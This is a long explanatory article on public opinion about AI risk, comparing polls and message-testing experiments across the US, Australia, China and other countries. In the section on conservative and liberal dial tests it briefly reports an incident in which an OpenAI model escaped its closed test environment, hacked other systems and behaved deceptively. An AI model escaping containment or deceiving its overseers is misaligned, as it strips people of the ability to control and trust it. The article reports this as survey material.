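The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a June 2026 report. Loss of human control was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many people described AI that "takes control". According to GZERO Media, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The share was far lower in The Argument's poll of American voters, at 6%, but those voters could name only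 their two most important issues.

Someone might use the words "takes control" about a machine that hasn't escaped. For example, a bank might let software refuse loans and employ nobody who can overrule it. The bank could switch the software off, but would rather not pay people to do the work. In the loss-of-control pathway, the bank would try to switch it off and fail.

Public First also asked whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada had the most negative balance of answers, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links the optimism in developing countries to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunity. It gives no country figures for loss of control, misuse or jobs.

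Loss of control does not seem to be the main reason for American pessimism. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reports that misinformation, deepfakes and job loss were Americans' top concerns in the poll. The share of Americans who expected AI to make society better fell from 40% in 2025 to 31% a year later, while the share who expected it to make society worse rose from 36% to 40%.

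Among Americans aged 18 to 24, a 4-point lead for "better" turned into a 13-point lead for "worse". If Public First questioned about 1,200 Americans each year, only about 140 would have been that young, and a 17-point swing could be due to chance. But Britons of the same age also became less positive about AI, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that their net positive feeling about AI fell from 62 points in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

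### What worries Australians most

Between 18 January and 5 February 2024, University of Queensland researchers asked more specific questions of 1,141 Australian adults from an online panel for the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA). They used multilevel regression with poststratification, which estimates how each type of person would answer, such as a woman in her thirties with a degree who lives in Victoria, and then combines the estimates according to each type's share of the population in the census.

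Participants rated 14 possible harms. They were most concerned about AI acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Other major concerns were job losses, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and AI failing while it runs critical infrastructure. Surveillance and bias worried them least.

The item at the top of Australians' concerns combines three complaints, and a person needs only one of them to feel concerned, so its position doesn't show that Australians worry most about losing control of AI. A father whose daughter got dangerous diet advice from a chatbot would call AI unsafe and untrustworthy without imagining that anybody had lost the ability to switch it off.

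The same problem affects a question about what the Australian government should do. The most popular priority was preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI", which could include almost any of the 14 harms. Preventing AI from causing human extinction was less popular, although at least a quarter of participants put it in their top three. Some people who fear extinction may have chosen the broader option because it covered extinction.

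Australian participants judged AI the third most likely cause of human extinction, after nuclear war and climate change and ahead of pandemics and asteroids. AI ranked lower among Britons answering in their own words and Americans choosing from YouGov's list, and Chinese students at two elite universities ranked it last. The Australian survey was about risks from AI, which may have made AI seem a more likely cause than it would have in a survey about extinction in general.

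About a third thought AI was at least "moderately likely" to cause extinction within 50 years. A later survey, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), polled 3,543 adults by text message in October 2025. It found that 25% believed AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. "Presents a risk" is a weaker claim than "moderately likely", so more people should agree with it, but the shorter period should reduce agreement. The rise in Roy Morgan's figures is therefore better evidence of a change in opinion than any comparison between the two surveys.

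In the 2024 SARA survey, about 80% of Australians agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only about 30% opposed developing AI. About 40% supported developing it, so at least 20% must have supported both AI development and making extinction prevention a priority.

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects linked to a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously, funded the 2024 survey. The funding is no reason to doubt the answers, but the choice of items matters. Safe AI Campaign, which campaigns for regulation, reported in *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) that the top concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. In another Australian survey, surveillance ranked near the bottom. Australians may mind companies collecting their data more than they fear a government watching them, or the two lists may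 have offered different alternatives.

### How much risk would Australians accept?

The second SARA survey, of 933 Australians, asked more about how safe AI should be. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Presumably they meant that AI should be that safe, not that it would be, since only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure its safety.

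The survey also found that 80% of participants said they would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Even a 50-year delay had majority support. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years.

The question about delay included the probabilities, so a person who privately thinks the risk is one in a million could still say what she would do if it were 5%. Someone who expects few benefits from advanced AI also gives up little by waiting. The answers are good evidence that most Australians would give up a lot of progress to avoid a catastrophe they had been told was fairly likely. They are much weaker evidence of how likely Australians think a catastrophe is, or of whether they picture a rogue machine, an engineered disease or a war.

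Noetel, one of the researchers, argues that Australians distrust AI because it falls so far short of the safety they expect. But in the same survey, the most common barriers to using AI were concern about privacy (57%) and distrust of the companies that make it (32%), neither of which requires a belief in catastrophe.

### When the machine obeys the wrong people

Australians also worry about people using AI as a weapon. In two survey rounds, in November 2024 and July 2025, the National Security College at the Australian National University (ANU) asked more than 12,000 people to rate 15 possible threats over the next decade. Canberra Daily's *ANU* reports that 77% were concerned about somebody using AI to attack Australians or Australian businesses, the highest figure for any threat.

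AI narrowly ranked first, ahead of a severe economic crisis, which worried 75%, disruption to critical supplies (74%), disinformation (73%) and foreign interference (72%). Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025) explains that these percentages combine people who saw a "major" threat with those who saw a "moderate" one, so AI might not come first if we counted only those who saw a "major" threat.

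In this pathway, people use AI to do harm, and the AI follows their instructions. The usual remedy for loss of control is to make AI systems reliably do what their operators tell them, but that would not help someone who fears the operators. It could even make things worse by making AI more useful to attackers.

The wording doesn't specify who the attackers are. In a survey about national security, many people probably thought of a hostile state, but a small-business owner could have thought of criminals who use AI to copy her voice and empty the company's account. The college asked about foreign interference separately, and people could be concerned about both.

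Most Australians don't put security first, despite concern about these threats. When the college asked what the government should prioritise over the next five years, 15% chose strengthening Australia's security, fewer than chose safe and peaceful communities (35%), economic prosperity (26%) or democratic rights (23%).

### Americans and the Dutch, in their own words

In the first surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch participants named AI when asked what might cause human extinction. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes this study by Alexia Georgiadis. The American figure dates from December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

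The Observatory asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It counted anyone who wrote "AI", "robots", "computers" or something similar as aware of the risk.

These surveys don't establish that the Dutch feared AI more. The American surveys had 300 participants each, and if the Dutch one was the same size, the margin of error for the difference would be between 4 and 5 points, which is larger than the gap. The participants were also volunteers from Prolific. One reader of the *Paper Summary* warned against drawing conclusions without weighting the sample, because people on Prolific are "quite liberal and quite educated" and 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Dutch volunteers were probably unrepresentative too, perhaps in different ways.

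Later results from Britain show how much the sample and method can matter. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, lists the Observatory's figure as 19% for both Britain and the Netherlands in *Polls and surveys*. Rethink Priorities got 9% in Britain in 2024 with a very similar question and weighted answers. This 10-point difference is more than twice the original gap between Americans and the Dutch. The surveys may have been run at different times, but opinion would have had to change very quickly to explain the whole difference.

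The Existential Risk Observatory's American surveys are safer to compare with one another, because they all used the same question and recruitment site. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. The last rise, of 10 points, is larger than the margin of error of about 7 points for a change between two surveys of this size. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance.

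The 34% is probably too high for Americans in general. In Britain, fewer people named AI in their own words than chose it from a list. In the American surveys, more people named AI (24% in December 2025) than chose it from YouGov's list a few months earlier (12% to 16%). The most likely explanation is that people who do paid tasks on Prolific think about AI more than other Americans do.

The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue systems caused the latest rise. Gault (2026) similarly notes in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that company insiders have repeatedly told Americans in recent months that AI could end all life on Earth. If news coverage is the reason, the figure could fall again when reporters turn to other subjects.

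### Disbelief or nearer problems?

Optimism in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil might mean that people there don't believe AI could escape control, that they have more urgent worries, or that they have never heard the idea. In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, people in sub-Saharan Africa raised most concerns less often than others. But only 6.7% of all participants raised existential risk, so even a large proportional difference between regions would amount to only a few percentage points.

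Young people in poorer countries seem quite willing to call AI dangerous when asked directly, so general disbelief in its dangers doesn't fit the evidence well. GlobeScan found that 39% of Gen Z in Indonesia and South Africa and 34% in Kenya called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with 40% in both India and the United States. The question didn't name a particular danger.

That would make sense if they don't mention machines taking over because they are thinking of nearer problems. A trader in Nairobi might think it quite possible that machines will one day take over. But if an interviewer asks her what could go wrong with AI, she may talk about the thieves who used a copy of her sister's voice to ask for money. If the interviewer asks specifically about machines taking over, she might say she is very worried.

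More urgent problems don't always stop people from feeling negatively about AI, however. Gault reports that in Gallup's 37-country survey, negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Palestinians have more urgent problems than almost anyone. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", but Egypt and Palestine aren't Western. Diego-Rosell also suggests that people already living with stress and worry may carry those feelings over to AI. The survey asked about emotions and didn't ask people to rank AI against other problems, so hardship could both worsen people's feelings about AI and stop them from mentioning it in an open interview.

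Many people in poorer countries have also heard too little about AI to disbelieve claims about it. In the 25-country survey by Pew Research Center (2025), only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard or read a lot about AI. Opinion in such countries may change quickly as people hear more. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise of any country in the data.

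Trust may matter as much as familiarity. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Morning Consult, a polling company, found that fear of AI was lower in countries where people trusted technology companies more. Someone can believe that AI is powerful enough to do terrible harm and still expect the government, or the company that built it, to stop it in time. That person rejects only the step in the loss-of-control pathway where nobody can switch the AI off.

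People in poorer countries may expect to gain more from AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that half of people in emerging economies believe AI's benefits outweigh its risks. People there also trust AI more than people in richer countries do. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, so younger or better-educated samples don't fully explain it.

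People who are hopeful about AI in this way may still want to slow it down. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that Public First found most people in favour of pausing AI development in almost all of the 15 countries. If there were fewer than four exceptions, at least one of the four most optimistic countries had a majority for a pause. Some people there who want a pause may fear losing control of AI, while others may only want time to find another job.

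## Which scenarios move which groups when researchers present them?

In experiments where Americans compare warnings about AI, they say that messages about jobs and children would do the most to make them act and that messages about extinction would do the least. But in experiments where each person reads only one kind of message and researchers look for a change in beliefs, headlines about an AI catastrophe make people rate AI as more capable of causing one.

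### The best and worst of four

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages against each other for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to involve the public in reducing AI risks. They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which respondents see a few items at a time and pick the best and the worst. Their choices produce a ranking of a long list without anyone having to order the whole list.

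On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans did this with 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each with four messages chosen at random, so they saw a given message about three times and a given theme about ten times.

Picking the best and worst of four messages reveals most of a person's ranking. Someone who picks A as best and D as worst ranks A first and D last, so only the order of B and C is unknown.

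*Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* (Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues, 2016) describes several ways to turn such choices into scores. The simplest is (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose people see a message about call-centre jobs 3,500 times and pick it as best 1,200 times and worst 500 times. Its score is (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. A message about extinction, shown equally often but picked as best 600 times and worst 1,300 times, would score −0.2.

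The method stops anxious respondents from calling everything "very concerning". But every question produces one best and one worst answer, so the scores always balance out around zero. If everybody became twice as afraid of both unemployment and extinction, the scores might not change. A low score for extinction in one group could mean that its members worry little about extinction, or that they worry a great deal about jobs.

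### What each group picked

Messages about jobs were the most persuasive overall. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health or existential risk as least persuasive, and those about existential risk ranked last.

| Group | How its choices stood out |
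|---|---|
| Women | Responded more than men to messages about children |
| People without children | Ranked children second |
| Aged 18–24 | Ranked existential risk fourth of six |
| Aged 25–34 | Responded most strongly to inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | Paid more attention to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over with adult children | Responded most strongly to children and jobs |
| Trump voters and the oldest people | Responded most to weapons of mass destruction |

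The result for people aged 25 to 34 could mean that inequality was their top theme, or only that they scored it higher than other age groups did. The second reading fits better with the finding that jobs and children beat more abstract themes in every group.

It is hard to tell whether age or politics explains the result for weapons, because older Americans are more likely to vote Republican. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the news at the time may also have affected it. They ran the test a few days before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack.

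Existential risk performed worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth among the youngest adults. The researchers' abstract overstates this by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the claim that existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

### Is fourth place among the youngest real?

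Trippenbach and colleagues don't give the size of each group. In AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 215 of the 1,007 likely US voters were aged 18 to 34. If Seismic's sample had the same proportion, it would include about 227 people under 35, perhaps 100 of them under 25.

A hundred people would be far too few for an ordinary poll question, but each of these people made 30 choices. If all 100 had chosen at random, the gap between two themes' scores would be less than about 0.06 in 19 cases out of 20. Weighting and real differences in taste would widen that range. Even in a group this small, a gap of 0.4, as in the call-centre example, would be unlikely to be due to chance, but themes with nearly equal scores could easily swap places. The comparison of groups shows the themes' ranks but not the gaps between them, so we can't tell from it whether the move from sixth place to fourth is real.

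Chance alone could also produce such a move, since a theme in last place can only go up and random variation will lift it in some groups. Careless answering would have the same effect, because people who click at random put the themes in a random order. Extinction would therefore rise in the youngest respondents' ranking if they were the least attentive, even if it frightened them no more than it frightened older respondents.

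Mühlbacher and colleagues also warn about comparing groups by simple counts of "best" and "worst" choices. The distance between "best" and "worst" may be large for one person and tiny for another, but the counts treat the two people alike. In health research, they argue, such scores can't show whether young and old people make different trade-offs between a longer life and fewer side effects. By the same reasoning, they can't show whether young and old people weigh extinction against unemployment differently.

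Three messages per theme is also very few. One mental health message, about someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the whole theme's average. Without it, the average was zero. The extinction messages may also have done worse partly because of their wording, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

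### Acting on a danger and believing in it

Seismic asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Someone might think that AI will probably wipe out humanity and that no petition will stop it, but that a law could keep chatbots from discussing suicide with teenagers. That person would pick the message about children as best and the one about extinction as worst, and would appear in the results as someone unmoved by extinction.

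People can agree with a message even if it would lose in a comparison with others. When Rethink Priorities showed Americans only the CAIS statement on extinction, 59% agreed with it.

These choices also may not predict real action. Jobs ranked first in a test of what would prompt political action, but people in Seismic's focus groups rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue, even though they cared deeply about jobs. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. MaxDiff scores also measure only how strong each message is compared with the others, so the top message might persuade half the country to sign a petition or almost nobody.

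Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things that relate to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Their results count against the first, since weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death but did better than extinction. The third fits better, because nobody has lived through an AI takeover, while most people know a child or have a job, and have seen pictures of Hiroshima.

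The researchers also recommend that campaigns start by talking about everyday harms to two receptive groups from Seismic's five-country survey, then move on to safety testing, audits and liability rules that would reduce catastrophic risks too. They take those risks seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to do worse. But the result suits their strategy, and a test with messages written by people who favour talking about extinction would be a useful check.

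A job-loss scenario has done well in tests of political videos. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports experiments on more than 1,000 videos, scored by how much they raised support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI raised that support more than videos on other topics did. In the example the report prints, AI eliminates 75% of jobs within five years, and "mass unemployment, foreclosures, and chaos" follow unless the government guarantees work, healthcare and housing. The example describes a complete pathway to catastrophe, but viewers may have liked the guarantees more than they believed the forecast. Blue Rose doesn't break down the videos' effects by group.

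### Headlines about catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe change beliefs. Critics fear that such warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants on Prolific, balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

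Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in how they were written. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

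The table shows what the catastrophe headlines did. The adjusted p-values allow for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
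| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

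A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step on the five-point scale. That is a fair amount for five headlines, though the effect might not last. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall, and in February the catastrophe headlines raised it. The control group read nothing, so part of these rises could come from reading any bad news about AI.

The one sign of distraction is the lower rating for the impact of present harms in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in June. But May was the only experiment with British participants, and the paper's main results combine them with the Americans. If the Americans didn't react at all, the Britons' rating would have had to fall by 0.84 points to produce the average. Judging by the p-values, May and June differ by more than chance would usually produce. The cause could be nationality,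 or that participants rated one present harm each in May and several in June. The data are public, so other researchers could check.

The main results aren't broken down by age, gender or politics either, so they show that headlines about catastrophe change beliefs on average, but not which groups change their beliefs.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that people are "much more worried about present risks". In the June experiment, people thought AI was less likely and less able to cause a catastrophe than to cause present harms. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if the catastrophe is the end of humanity. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves little room near the top to separate a disaster from a very bad problem.

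The experiments also measured only what individuals think. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, talk of existential risk could still affect what governments regulate and what funders pay for, even if newspaper readers keep worrying about bias and jobs.

### Newcomers, conservatives and a real incident

People who know little about AI risk may change their minds the most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI developed "unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and estimates tended to rise more among people who had been less familiar with the subject (a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and change). People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, as the starting median of 50% suggests. Those who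 already knew the arguments may also have started with higher estimates, which would have left less room for an increase.

Conservatives and liberals seem to need different evidence before they take warnings of catastrophe seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions while listening to scripts. The first script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

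For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect and says the new script worked with men and women of both ideologies.

So the conservatives in the first round may have doubted the executives more than the scenario, since an executive who warns that his own product could end the world can sound as if he is advertising it. If that put them off, a party gap in a survey about extinction could depend on who has been issuing the warnings lately. The evidence is thin, because Engagious gives no scores or group sizes and also changed other parts of the script. For instance, it added a line to the second version admitting that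 the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The conservatives also worried more than the liberals about other countries, especially China, getting AI chips and using them against the United States. This finding and Trump voters' response to messages about weapons of mass destruction somewhat support the idea that Republicans tend to picture AI in an enemy's hands. Responses to Annenberg's question about competition with China suggested, if anything, the opposite, but that question was about AI's effect on competition, not about an attack.

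The claim that AI is making people dumber did poorly with the focus groups, although cognitive atrophy is among the most common fears in surveys. Participants who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, but they worried about its effect on children. Engagious replaced the line with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, and slightly more so among liberals.

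## Why do groups differ, and how much does group membership explain?

Knowing an American's age, sex, race, education and party barely improves a guess about how much they worry about AI. Groups do differ on average, and researchers have proposed several reasons: differences in how exposed people's jobs are to AI, how much they trust the institutions in charge of it, whether they have lived through an earlier economic upheaval, what news and films they watch, and how often they use AI at work. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that questioned each person once, so it can show that two things go together but not which came first.

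### Exposed jobs and everyday use

Fear of AI does not simply follow exposure to it, since the people whose work AI does best seem to be among the least worried. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025) found in July 2025 that knowledge workers, in fields such as IT, finance, education and management, were the only occupational group with more excited people than concerned ones, at 39% to 16%. Among manual and service workers, 22% were mainly excited and 31% mainly concerned. In healthcare and other caring work, the figures were 12% and 27%.

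The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* reports, however, that in a later survey of 1,051 adults, from December 2025, knowledge workers were the only occupational group significantly more likely to see AI as a threat to employment. An accountant may enjoy using AI because it does much of her work, and expect firms to hire fewer accountants for the same reason. Exposure to AI could therefore make her more worried about job losses without making her more concerned about AI in general.

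Despite the December result, knowledge workers as a whole may be no more pessimistic than anyone else. The survey's job questions focused on communication fields such as journalism, and the analysis compared people with similar attitudes to AI. Exposure also explained only part of the gap between women and men in North America.

Young people's fear may reflect what is already happening in the job market. *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that employment among younger workers in fields exposed to AI has begun to decline.

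The South Carolina researchers conclude that experience with AI matters more than social position in explaining how optimistic people are about it. They built an optimism index from people's answers about whether professionals may use AI, how much good it does, how well they can spot AI-written text and how serious its risks are. Frequent users scored as more optimistic, as did people who were satisfied with AI or thought it made them more productive. Occupation made no meaningful difference.

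Part of this result is circular, because people who think AI makes them productive score highly on an index that includes beliefs about productivity. The result for frequent use is more informative, but attitudes also affect use. Of the people who had not used AI for work or study, nearly half gave lack of trust as the main reason.

Distrust of this kind differs from fear of what AI will do to the world. In the December survey, worries about job losses, disinformation and democracy did not predict whether people used AI. People can use a chatbot every day and still expect AI to ruin the country, or avoid chatbots simply because they get facts wrong.

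### Trust, news and films

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people see AI as part of a system that either works for them or doesn't. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's harms. Only 31% of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. While 33% thought AI developers had the public's interests and safety in mind, 42% thought they did not.

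The researchers connect this with separate polling by Edelman, a communications firm, which found that richer people trust institutions more and poorer people more often feel aggrieved. The idea is plausible, but it relies on two surveys of different people. To test it, a pollster would need to check whether poorer people who trust institutions are as relaxed about AI as richer people who do.

Comparisons between countries give the idea some support. According to The Next Web, Americans trust their own government to regulate AI less than people in any other country surveyed, and they are among the most concerned about AI. But trust also depends on which government people are asked about. Poushter and colleagues found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China, so people who trust their own government may still fear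 what those two countries will allow.

Trust also doesn't reduce every fear. Americans who trusted the government worried less about misinformation in the University of South Carolina's summer survey, but more about job losses in its winter survey. Perhaps they believe both officials who say they will deal with misinformation and officials who warn about job losses.

The experiments with headlines about catastrophe found that news can change what people believe about AI. This could explain why groups differ only if they get different news, and age groups do. Over half of Americans aged 18 to 24 prefer to get their news from social media, while around 60% of those aged 65 and over prefer television. Yet the December survey found that which media channels people used made little difference to their overall outlook on AI. The amount of news they followed mattered more, and those who followed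 digital news closely were more sceptical.

Some stories also get much more attention than others. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the open letter calling for a pause and the CAIS statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides connected with chatbots. This contrast fits the way people responded to Seismic's messages about children, although people can search for a subject without fearing it.

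Films are the hardest influence to measure. Trippenbach and colleagues name *The Matrix*, *The Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina* as familiar reference points for a machine takeover. They think such stories help people picture losing control of AI, but also make the idea easy to dismiss as Hollywood fiction. To show that fiction explains a difference between groups, researchers would have to compare people who know these stories with similar people who don't. That would be difficult in a country where nearly everybody has heard of the Terminator.

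### What people want from a judge

The most systematic attempt to explain national differences is by Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. They surveyed 500 people in each country, including Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Japan and New Zealand, about AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. The samples matched each country's population on age and gender.

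Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a person should be to do each job well. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential". Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

The researchers counted the traits on which AI met the requirement. Suppose a man in Lagos thinks a judge should score 95 for fairness and 85 for intelligence, and believes AI could reach 70 and 95. For him, AI is intelligent enough to be a judge but not fair enough. The theory predicts that the lower his total across all eight traits, the more he will fear an AI judge. A shortfall of one point counts the same as a shortfall of 60.

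A single rule like this can produce different fears in two countries even when neither is more hostile to technology. If both countries have the same opinion of AI, but people in one want care workers to be warm and people in the other want them to be competent, the first country will probably be more afraid of AI care workers.

The prediction held only weakly for individuals. Each additional trait that AI satisfied was associated with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, and the number of traits satisfied explained 0.4% of the variation in fear. With national averages for each job, it explained 40%. Averaging 500 people cancels out most of their individual differences, so a weak tendency in individuals can become a strong pattern in averages.

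The 40% figure also explains less about national differences than it appears to. People nearly everywhere agree about which jobs they least want AI to do. AI judges were the most feared or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the jobs, the share fell to 15%. Their analysis also gave each country its own starting level of fear, so it can better explain why Indians' fear varies from job to job than why Indians are more afraid than Japanese people overall.

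Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. The last three were also the only countries where the predicted pattern failed to appear. Dong and colleagues don't read much into this, because chance should produce a few exceptions among 20 countries. But if the three exceptions were random, the probability that they would be exactly the three least fearful countries is 1 in 1,140. Dong and colleagues also raise the possibility that matching traits to jobs matters less where average fear is low.

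National wealth, religiosity, the rule of law and several measures of culture had no significant correlation with fear for any of the six jobs. But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so moderate effects could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also didn't measure anxiety about losing work or privacy, which might explain some of the same differences.

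Although an AI judge would fall short of a catastrophe, the study suggests one reason people might imagine different disasters. Someone who thinks government mainly needs fairness will see a different danger in AI officials than someone who thinks it mainly needs competence.

### The last bus

An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that fear can produce the same behaviour and survey answers as enthusiasm, and that China's recent history explains why. The Chinese averages, which look like evidence of a confident public, may therefore partly reflect fear.

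In the 1990s, the Chinese government exposed state enterprises to the market under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, many of them in the industrial northeast. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, employers laid off half of the 300,000 industrial workers. These workers often lost more than their wages, because their work unit, or *danwei*, had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold in a decade.

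According to the essay, people who saw change ruin some neighbours and enrich others learned that nobody could stop it and that the only safe response was to join early. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality. People once saw learning English this way, and later learning to code. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026, people queued outside technology companies to have the AI agent OpenClaw installed on their phones, despite official warnings about its security.

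A retired steelworker in that queue might be excited about his new assistant or afraid of what happens to people who don't have one. Either way, he could truthfully tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Asterisk cites figures showing that 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% expected it to replace jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% gave both answers.

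The argument about polls is convincing and also applies outside China. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that the same people often felt both excited and nervous across the 32 countries it covered.

The historical explanation is harder to establish. The essay relies on interviews, songs, official slogans and crowd behaviour, but by its own account an eager crowd looks much like a frightened one. The essay also describes some Chinese enthusiasm as genuine, since many people gained from fast trains and mobile payments. The layoffs can't explain why Nigerians and Indians are hopeful about AI too.

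A survey could compare people over 50 in Shenyang with people of the same age in the Pearl River Delta. If memories of the layoffs matter, the northeasterners should be just as willing to use AI but more afraid of being left behind. Finding no difference wouldn't refute the essay, because it claims that the last-bus mentality has since spread across regions and classes. Dong and colleagues asked Chinese people directly about fear and got low scores, but they asked about AI judges and doctors, not about losing one's place in the economy.

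### Shared risks, unequal benefits

Melbourne Business School and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed people in 47 countries and found that they had similar views about AI's risks and similar experiences of its harms. Their answers should have varied much more if history and culture gave each nation its own fears. Overall, 43% had personally experienced or seen many of the harms, and 64% worried that AI content and bots were manipulating elections.

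Countries differed more in how they weighed the risks against the benefits. In emerging economies, half of people thought the benefits were greater. In advanced economies, 38% thought so, while 37% thought the risks were greater and 25% thought the two balanced. People in a country can therefore seem unworried because they expect more benefit, even though they see the same dangers as people elsewhere. Similarly, American women and men differ more in how much good they expect from AI than in how much harm.

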